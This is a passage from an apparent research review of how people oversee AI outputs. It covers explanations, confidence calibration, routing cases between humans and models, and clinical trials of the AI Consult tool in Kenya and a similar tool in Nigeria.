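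Explanations can help reviewers catch a model's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who read a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, the best results on both measures. They were also the only group to outscore the model working alone. Explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, whereas checking a factual claim usually requires outside information. If so, explanations may be more useful for checking a calculation than a medical history.

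Finally, reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree with the model, as Bainbridge warned. A colonoscopy study from 2025 measured how often doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% before they began to use AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a signal, not proof, because the patients or the workload could have changed between the two periods the study compared. If the loss is real, a hospital that measures its reviewers' catch rate only when it introduces a tool will overestimate the rate a few years later.

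### Evidence without a verdict

If a verdict discourages people from checking, the software could show only the evidence it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with crowdworkers who checked sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and reported its confidence. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output.

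The researchers concentrated on the 280 of the 1,918 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. It was right on only 60.5% of them. Unaided people averaged 69.3% in this round, and those who saw search results and quotations averaged 73.3%. None of the other displays produced a significant improvement.

Evidence alone worked because it helped people when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. When the verdict was right, people with the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% unaided. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that chance could explain. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled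 out. Adding a confidence score to a bare verdict also led people to rely too much on the verdict, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated.

Showing people two opposing arguments avoided this over-reliance, but didn't help them when the fact-checker was right. Similarly, when Si and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim, people followed wrong explanations less often but were no more accurate overall than those who only read the passages.

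Radiologists in another experiment did best with a full explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and the others got GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| Format | Accuracy compared with control | Followed GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
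|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right. The ranked list's poor performance is surprising, since doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps five plausible diagnoses made the list look complete, so radiologists chose from it when they should have considered others.

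However, step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because GPT-4's own diagnoses were more accurate in that format. They were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave a single answer and 65% for the first item when it gave a list. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The figures for wrong diagnoses rest on only four to seven cases per format. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may also replace it with another wrong one, so the catch rates were probably lower than the last column implies.

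### Which repairs help

Three of these studies show how often people were right when the AI was wrong and how often they were right when it was right. The first figure corresponds to the catch rate, and 100% minus the second corresponds to the wrong-override rate. People who saw only evidence or the question alone never saw the AI's answer, so for them these are rates of disagreement. The last column uses the earlier formula, w/(c + w), to give the model error rate above which people improve on the model.

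| What people saw | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right | People help above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: claim only | 49% | 61% | 44% |
| Si and colleagues: explanation with verdict | 35% | 87% | 27% |
| Si and colleagues: passages | 54% | 79% | 28% |
| Jain and colleagues: sentence only | 61.5% | 71.3% | 32% |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | 64.0% | 79.3% | 24% |
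| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*: explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% | 19% |

Replacing ChatGPT's explanation with passages raised the catch rate by 19 points, the largest gain in the table, but it also raised wrong overrides from 13% to 21%, so the model error rate at which reviewers become useful hardly changed. Giving people search results and quotations instead of nothing reduced wrong overrides by 8 points and raised the catch rate by 2.5 points, though the latter estimate is uncertain. An office that measured only the catch rate would choose the passages and might not notice that the extra wrong overrides had offset nearly all of the gain.

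At these rates, none of these reviewers would improve a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. The rates would probably change, because these tasks were difficult and most participants weren't specialists. A trained caseworker checking a date on a form will rarely change a correct one. But the 1% wrong-override rate in the running example is optimistic for any work requiring judgement, and an organisation should measure its own rate before concluding that review helps.

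*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, which was averaged from three models of different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The published summary doesn't report separate results for correct and incorrect advice, so it's unclear whether the warnings also led physicians to reject good advice.

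The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. Researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's output, so the other models had no reason to share them. In ordinary use, models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and the light would then be green even though ChatGPT's answer was wrong.

Training has a weaker record. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and were still misled, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Teaching people where a particular model tends to fail has also brought limited benefits. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) argues that this is partly because of how researchers measure success. In its user study, the teaching showed no benefit on one task when measured by the combined accuracy of person and model, but appeared effective on an alternative measure. People may learn to recognise the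 model's weaknesses without being able to supply the right answer themselves.

In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested three remedies: showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiments with confidence scores provide little evidence that showing probabilities works by itself.

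The AI fact-checker's confidence helped more when Jain and colleagues used it to choose which sentences people should judge. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when they kept its verdicts where it was confident and used a majority vote of unaided people for the other 280 sentences. It reached 91.3% when the people voting also saw the search results and quotations. This method needed several people per sentence, and it worked because people did better than the fact-checker on the sentences where it was less confident.

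The best display also changed as people gained experience. In a later round, more practised crowdworkers were right on 82.7% of all sentences without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. Search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult cases, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. An organisation that chooses a display by testing new staff would therefore have to repeat the test once they know the job.

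## Whether better calibration leads to better decisions

The usual reason for showing people a model's confidence is to help them decide when to rely on the model. Suppose a caseworker is right about 80% of claims. If the model's confidence is calibrated, she can accept its answer when it reports 95% and keep her own when it reports 60%. If the model reports 95% on claims it gets right only 70% of the time, she will replace her own answers with less accurate ones.

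The experiments in the previous section give this idea little support, since confidence scores had no significant benefit on average. Two other experiments tested calibration more directly by changing the confidence people saw while keeping the model's answers the same.

### Skewed and corrected confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether people do better when advice looks more confident than it should. Online participants answered 32 two-choice questions. Depending on the task, they judged which period a painting came from, which American city a photo showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or how much somebody earned. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. Each task had 50 participants, who were randomly assigned to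 see either the original confidence or an exaggerated one.

To choose the exaggeration, the researchers first recorded how people respond to advice. Participants changed their mark only about half the time. The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to find the adjustment that should produce the most accurate final answers. The adjustment has the form

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β)))

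where A is the raw score behind the recommended answer. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%.

Participants improved more with the exaggerated confidence on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, their final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on the paintings, 1.7 points higher on the cities, and 5.2 points higher overall. The gain across both countries is unlikely to be due to chance.

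But the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. It came from averaging earlier participants' answers, not from an AI model. If the advice had been worse than the participants' own judgement, exaggerating its confidence would probably have done harm. Participants also never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't notice the exaggeration, whereas staff who use a tool for months might learn to discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

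Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared raw confidence with calibrated confidence. They asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 skin images, three of which showed melanoma. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the answer of a model that was right on 12 of the images, and then gave a final answer. One group saw no confidence score, another saw the model's raw percentage, a third saw a calibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the calibrated confidence as a frequency, in a sentence about 100 similar images. Calibration lowered the model's average confidence from 88% to 80%, which matched its accuracy on these images.

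Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the model. Only the group that saw frequencies switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was high, as people would if they were using the confidence scores. Nalisnick and colleagues cite this study as evidence that confidence scores help whether or not they are calibrated, but neither calibrated nor uncalibrated percentages had a measurable effect on when participants switched. When the model was wrong and a participant was right at first, the participant switched to the wrong answer in 46 of 86 cases, and this rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

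The frequency format may have worked because it exaggerated the model's uncertainty. For a confidence of 72%, participants read that the model would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. But a model that is 72% confident about each of 100 images would call all of them benign, and 72 would be. The same formula turns 95% into about 90 benign images, so a difference of 23 points in confidence appears as a difference of 39 images. Each group also had only about a dozen people, so the result needs repeating.

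In one image in this study, 86% of participants initially identified a cancer that the model called benign with a raw confidence of 94%. Calibration can lower the confidence of all such outputs, but it can't pick out the one that most people would recognise as wrong.

### Calibrating against the person's judgement

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) explains why even a perfectly rational person can make poor decisions when using a model's calibrated confidence. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 60% risk of a serious illness, and 60% of them have it. The model has no data on how patients look, but half of them look ill to a nurse. Of those, 90% have the illness, compared with 30% of the others. The model's estimate is right on average, but too low for the patients who look ill and too high for the rest.

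The nurse might expect to correct for this by combining the score with what she sees. That can fail too, as a second group of patients shows. The model gives them a 70% risk, which is again correct on average, but their illness is harder to see:

| Model's score | Risk if the patient looks ill | Risk if the patient looks well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% |
| 70% | 75% | 65% |

Suppose a treatment's side effects are so bad that it is worthwhile only for patients whose risk is above 80%. The nurse should treat only patients who look ill and have a score of 60%. But if she trusts higher scores more, she will also treat patients who look ill and have a score of 70%. To avoid this mistake, she would have to learn that, among patients who look ill, a higher score means a lower risk. The two researchers show that when a model is calibrated only in the usual sense, a person who relies more on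 higher confidence may never make the best decisions.

They propose that the model's confidence should be aligned with the person's. In symbols, if h and h′ are two levels of the nurse's confidence that a patient is ill, and b and b′ are two of the model's scores, then

P(ill | h, b) ≤ P(ill | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Under this condition, if the nurse is at least as worried about one patient as about another, and the model gives the first patient at least as high a score, the first patient's risk must be at least as high. The risks in the table violate this condition, since they fall from 90% to 75% when the score rises.

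One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the nurse's confidence. Before seeing the score, she would record whether the patient looks ill, and the software would then show 90%, 30%, 75% or 65%. To do this, the hospital needs past cases that include both the nurse's recorded impression and the diagnosis established later. The new score already accounts for her impression, so she must not raise it again for a patient who looks ill.

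*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), by the same researchers, found that closer alignment was associated with better decisions. However, the participants were doing simple tasks, so it's uncertain how much a nurse would benefit.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) argue in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that alignment should also make it easier to learn from experience when to follow a model. If a nurse has five levels of confidence and the model has 100 possible scores, there are 500 combinations, and she may have to learn what to do for each one separately. If her confidence and the model's scores are aligned, she needs to learn only five cut-offs for the model's score, one for each level of her confidence.

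The paper measures regret, the total amount by which her decisions fall short of the best possible ones during learning. Over T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B possible scores, regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as √(HBT). With perfect alignment, a simple learning method can keep regret to about √(HT log T). For 10,000 decisions by this nurse, the two expressions are about 2,200 and 680, ignoring constants.

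These results assume that the doctor finds out what was wrong with every patient, including those she didn't treat. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the lab results arrive gets that feedback, but a caseworker who rejects a claim may never learn whether it was valid. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested their method on data from two earlier experiments and found that it could still do well when alignment was imperfect. They didn't test whether people learn faster on the job.

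### Merging two calibrated judgements

An organisation could combine people's judgements with the model's using a fixed rule, so that it doesn't rely on people to interpret confidence. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that calibration alone does not make such a rule safe.

The theorem covers questions with two possible answers. Each party gives a calibrated probability, and a rule turns each pair of probabilities into a yes or a no. Whoever writes the rule doesn't know how the two parties' judgements relate to each other. A rule is reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, whatever the cases look like. Under the theorem, every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when the other party is completely certain.

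An invented example shows how merging can go wrong. A caseworker and a model each estimate the probability that a claim is valid:

| Claims | Caseworker's probability | Model's probability | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 30% | 60 |
| 200 | 30% | 80% | 60 |
| 500 | 80% | 80% | 500 |

Both are calibrated. For instance, the caseworker gives 700 claims an 80% chance of being valid, and 560 of them are. Each would make 200 errors alone, by accepting 140 invalid claims and rejecting 60 valid ones. If the office follows whichever is more confident, it accepts all 900 claims and makes 280 errors, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. Averaging the two probabilities leads to the same decisions.

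If the office had compared past pairs of judgements with the outcomes, it would know that most disputed claims are invalid. It could then reject all disputed claims and make only 120 errors. But that rule would fail in an office where most disputed claims are valid, which is why no rule works everywhere. Merging can also succeed if the two parties' errors are independent, as in the classic argument that a jury's majority is more reliable than a single juror. The theorem implies only that an organisation needs to know something about how the two sets of judgements are related, not that merging usually fails.

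Under the exception for certainty, one party can make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. If a calibrated model gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, nothing the caseworker knows can change the answer. A probability of 99% is not enough, because the model could be wrong in most of the cases where it gives 99% and the caseworker disagrees. Few models can be trusted completely, though a mechanical check, such as whether a column adds up, comes close.

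Even with a good merging formula, better calibration doesn't always improve the result. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 70% chance that a growth is malignant. A doctor looks at the same image and agrees that it is malignant. This doctor says "malignant" for 80% of malignant growths and 20% of benign ones, so the formula described at the start raises the probability to 90%. But if the doctor saw nothing the model hadn't already taken into account, the formula has counted the same evidence twice, and the probability should still be 70%.

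Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with about 29,000 human classifications of photos. They used temperature scaling to vary an image model's calibration, then merged its output with the human answers. The best-calibrated version never gave the best merged predictions, perhaps because a less confident model partly offsets the double counting. They then used images of skin lesions and simulated the person with other programs. When these programs had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, none of which the model had, the best-calibrated model gave the best merged predictions. For this kind of merging, calibration is most useful when the person has separate information.

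### Letting software choose who decides

Delegation avoids merging altogether. The rule mentioned at the start, which is standard in research on learning to defer, sends case x to the person if

P(person is right | x) > max P(y | x)

where the right-hand side is the model's probability for its most likely answer y. Chow's rule, by contrast, sends every case below a fixed confidence to review. Suppose a model is 80% confident about a handwritten form and about a complicated calculation of income. If caseworkers get 95% of such forms right but only 70% of such calculations, the software should send them the form and let the model do the calculation.

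The benefit of calibration is easy to see when software uses the model's confidence to decide who handles a claim, because nobody has to interpret a percentage. Suppose the model reports 90% confidence on 1,000 claims but is right on only 75% of them, and caseworkers would be right on 85%. The software leaves the claims with the model, which makes 250 errors. After recalibration, the software sends them to the caseworkers, who make 150 errors.

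However, the software also has to estimate how often the person would be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that delegation moves the burden of calibration to the router, the component that assigns each case to the person or the model. The model and the person can each be calibrated for broad groups, but the router's estimates must be fine-grained enough to separate the cases where the person does better from those where the model does. The more a person's skill varies from case to case, the more information the router needs about it. At the extreme, the router would need so much information about the person's judgement that the person might be unnecessary.

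The router can't do this if the person uses information the router never receives. Suppose a model is right for 75% of patients with similar records. Their doctor is right for 95% of the half she knows well and 50% of the rest, or 72.5% overall. A router that has only the records will send every patient to the model and get 75% right. If the records showed which patients the doctor knows well, the router could send her those and get 85% right. A small workflow change might help, such as asking the doctor whether she knows the patient before the software assigns the case. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that merging suits such situations better than routing, because the doctor's answer reflects some of what she knows.

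In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google described CoDoC, software that learns from past cases when to accept a model's reading and when to defer to clinicians. In a well-known test on records from a British breast screening programme, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with two readers and an arbiter, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Mammography is a favourable case for delegation, because much of what a radiologist uses is in the images. The test also relied on decisions radiologists had already made, and they might read cases differently if they knew the software was sending them only the difficult ones.

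### When the model or the person changes

People who work with a tool learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. This may be why a better model lowered the team's performance in the study by Bansal and others mentioned earlier. Suppose a tool makes 500 errors in 10,000 claims, 400 of them on claims from self-employed people. Caseworkers have noticed, so they check only those claims and correct 60% of the errors in them, which leaves 260 errors overall. An update then cuts the tool's errors to 350, with 50 on claims from self-employed people and 300 on other claims. If the caseworkers still check only the claims from self-employed people, and still correct 60% of the errors in them, they correct 30 errors and leave 320.

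Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should check how many cases the new version gets wrong that the old version got right. A deployer can run the same check on a set of past cases before installing an update. Automatic routing has an advantage after an update because engineers can recalibrate the new version, and the software will immediately send different claims to the caseworkers. The caseworkers would need time to discover the new weak spots themselves.

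Using a model can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised first with the correct answers and then with the predictions of a model that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were often close to certain, and a third saw only the model's answers. Everyone then judged 120 cells without help.

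Calibration error (zero is perfect) fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that had seen the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other groups. Accuracy rose by about 3 points in every group. At the start, the novices were right about 70% of the time but gave nearly half of the cells a probability of being a blast of at most 10% or at least 90%. Near-certainty suited the model, which was right 94% of the time, but novices who copied it would have stayed overconfident. The cautious display seems mainly to have made people more cautious in general, since that group didn't become clearly better than the others at telling blasts from other cells.

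The paper also cites a 2025 study by Li and others in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's average confidence and stayed there, which made the overconfident majority worse calibrated. This could undermine calibration against a nurse's own judgement. If months of work with a very confident tool make her more certain about every patient, her recorded impressions may become a less reliable guide to which patients are ill. The hospital would then have to recalibrate the score as her judgement changes, even if the model and the patients stay the same.

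### When calibration pays

Better calibration most clearly improves decisions when software uses the model's confidence to route cases, because the software applies the same threshold every time. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people who saw percentages mostly ignored the differences between them. An organisation that only displays a percentage therefore has much less reason to expect that correcting it will improve decisions, though a badly overconfident percentage could still mislead people who do take it into account.

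The mix of cases also has to be stable, for the reasons given in the case for improving the model. With delegation, the estimate of the person's accuracy can go out of date too. In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose a longer queue lowers the caseworkers' accuracy from 85% to 70%. Software still set to 85% will keep sending them the claims, and they will make 300 errors, more than the 250 the model would have made. An office therefore has to keep measuring the accuracy of both its staff and its model.

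Calibrating the model on its own data is enough for good routing only if the person knows little that the model doesn't. Otherwise, the organisation can combine the two judgements using a rule fitted to past pairs of judgements, or calibrate the model's score against what the person records.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) measures what a person adds to a model's predictions by calculating how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with both the predictions and the person's decisions than with the predictions alone. The same method can show which evidence people fail to use. When Guo and colleagues applied it to an experiment on spotting faked videos, they found that the model made much better use of flickering faces than the participants did. Participants still underused this clue after seeing the model's predictions.

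A hospital could run a simpler version of this check by having nurses record their impressions before they see the score. In the example above, among patients with scores of 60%, it would expect about 45 of 50 who looked ill to have the illness, compared with about 15 of 50 who looked well. A gap that large would mean the nurses notice something important that the score doesn't reflect. If the illness were equally common in both groups, the nurses' impressions would add nothing to a score of 60%, and the hospital could route those patients without asking the nurses.

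## What trials in live health care show

The experiments in the last two sections mostly used written cases, stored images or online volunteers. Staff in a working clinic also have queues, colleagues and the option of ignoring the software, so a tool may do better or worse there than in those experiments. Most live trials compare staff who have a tool with staff who don't, which can show whether the tool is worth having but not whether to improve the model or reorganise the work. A few studies help with that choice because the workflow varied while the model stayed much the same.

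### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see the patients. In early 2024 Penda gave them a button that sent their notes to a language model for comments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team checked 100 of the model's responses, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice.

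Penda responded by changing the workflow. The next version, AI Consult, ran in the background of every visit from January 2025 and checked the notes each time a clinician finished a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked a moderate problem, which the clinician could view or ignore. A serious problem produced a red pop-up, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

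The timing of the advice mattered a great deal. Penda first considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. It chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because a slower reasoning model, though better on hard questions, would have given its advice too late.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool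 and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

### What changed after the first month

The model also checked the notes of clinicians in the other group, but the software hid the results from them. Penda called this shadow mode. It made it possible to compare how often a serious problem remained at the end of a visit when clinicians could see the alerts and when they couldn't.

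At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. Later the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw them and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. The reduction in errors also grew for three of the four types that the physicians rated:

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|
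| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

During the first month, Penda's staff found that the software had slowed because so many clinicians were using it at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. They also adjusted the prompts and alert thresholds, partly because the tool had been flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

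In March, Penda began coaching clinicians. It told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues, and an experienced user at each clinic gave advice. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda taught them to write during the visit.

This is good evidence that a tool can need much more than a capable model, but weaker evidence for coaching in particular. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) links the fall in unresolved alerts to the coaching, but the faster responses and better thresholds arrived at nearly the same time. New prompts and thresholds also change what the tool outputs, so they are partly repairs to the model. The larger reduction in diagnostic errors in the main period could easily be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for the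 two periods overlap, although the change in unresolved alerts is much clearer.

Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits in which an initial check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of the skill loss Bainbridge feared. They may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the software. Their notes became longer, and the physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes.

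A correct alert cannot help if the clinician never sees it. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The software did not reliably display red alerts at that time, so the clinician may never have seen them. In the group whose alerts were hidden from clinicians, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether either patient would have survived had the alerts been seen, but these cases show that hiding alerts for a comparison raises an ethical problem once the alerts are good enough to act on.

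OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it and took part in the analysis. The study's figures don't fully support the claim in OpenAI's announcement that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor". Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green. Some of these findings may reflect differences in judgment, since the physicians agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. Still, a better model could probably have caught many errors that this one missed.

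### The randomised trial

In a second trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult helped patients. The trial ran from April to July 2025 at all 16 clinics, with 103 clinical officers randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, including return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency or higher-level care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided what counted as a failure.

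Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval is also consistent with no effect or a small harm.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. If treatment fails more often at that clinic regardless of who sees the patient, the unadjusted percentages make the tool look worse than it is. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted estimate, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.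 The raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI Consult. The model cost about four cents a patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

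This trial's funding was more independent than the first study's. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

### Why better notes did not mean fewer treatment failures

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Its designers chose a sample large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but halving failures is a lot to expect from a tool that prevented about one in eight treatment errors in the earlier study. If half of all treatment failures resulted from clinicians' errors and the tool prevented 15% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.85%, or about seven fewer failures among 4,700 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would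 take about 139,000 people.

Treatment failure within 14 days is also a poor measure of some of the tool's benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described seeing a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, the child would have gone home. If his cold had then cleared up, that visit might have counted as a success under the trial's measure, despite the missed heart defect.

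Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of the quality of care. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they thought they needed. A tool that stops clinicians from prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could therefore make some patients less satisfied.

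Another explanation is that clinicians did not act on enough of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's outputs with red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They rated 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed only 19.5% of the advice in full, and the physicians judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about it unjustified:

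| Clinician's response | Alerts | Judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed in full | 195 | 15 |
| Followed in part | 573 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 214 |

Most of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who followed only part of the tool's advice. For instance, a clinician might add anaemia to the list of diagnoses but not arrange treatment. A clinic that tracks only whether staff respond to alerts would miss these decisions.

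These figures strongly support working on the workflow, since the clinicians already had advice that the physicians considered good. The trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, whereas Penda had actively promoted it in the main period of the 2025 study. But coaching wasn't randomly assigned, so the comparison can't show that it would have reduced treatment failures. The earlier study also ended only four days before the trial began, so any clinicians in the control group who had used AI Consult in March may have kept habits they learned from it.

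The notes may also have improved more than the care. The software let clinicians copy parts of the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the better wording may have been the model's. The trial found no clear improvement in several specific decisions. Among feverish patients whose treatment the researchers assessed, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, which included no antibiotic where none was needed. The tool also did not clearly improve the prescribing of malaria drugs, the treatment of high blood pressure, or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, but a large improvement in care should have appeared in at least a few of them.

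GPT-4o was already an old model when the results came out, and a newer one might give better advice. A newer model would not by itself get clinicians to follow the advice, and a small benefit would still be hard to detect in a trial of the same size.

### A similar tool in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because the physician had seen the patient, the ratings did not rely only on notes. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

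After seeing the model's advice, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that the model helped them give better care in 95% of encounters. But the physicians who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine was 2.5 percentage points lower after revision, but the revised plans included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

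Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 of these patients reached a more favourable conclusion:

| Who rated the plans for the same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, from the notes | 63% | 16 points fewer |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 4 points fewer (could be chance) |

The academic doctors may have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, for whom they saw more benefit in the extra treatment the model recommended. The researchers had also picked these 59 patients because the physicians' ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot. Still, anyone who judges care only from the notes can't see what the notes leave out, and an office that audits benefit decisions by rereading its own files would have the same problem.

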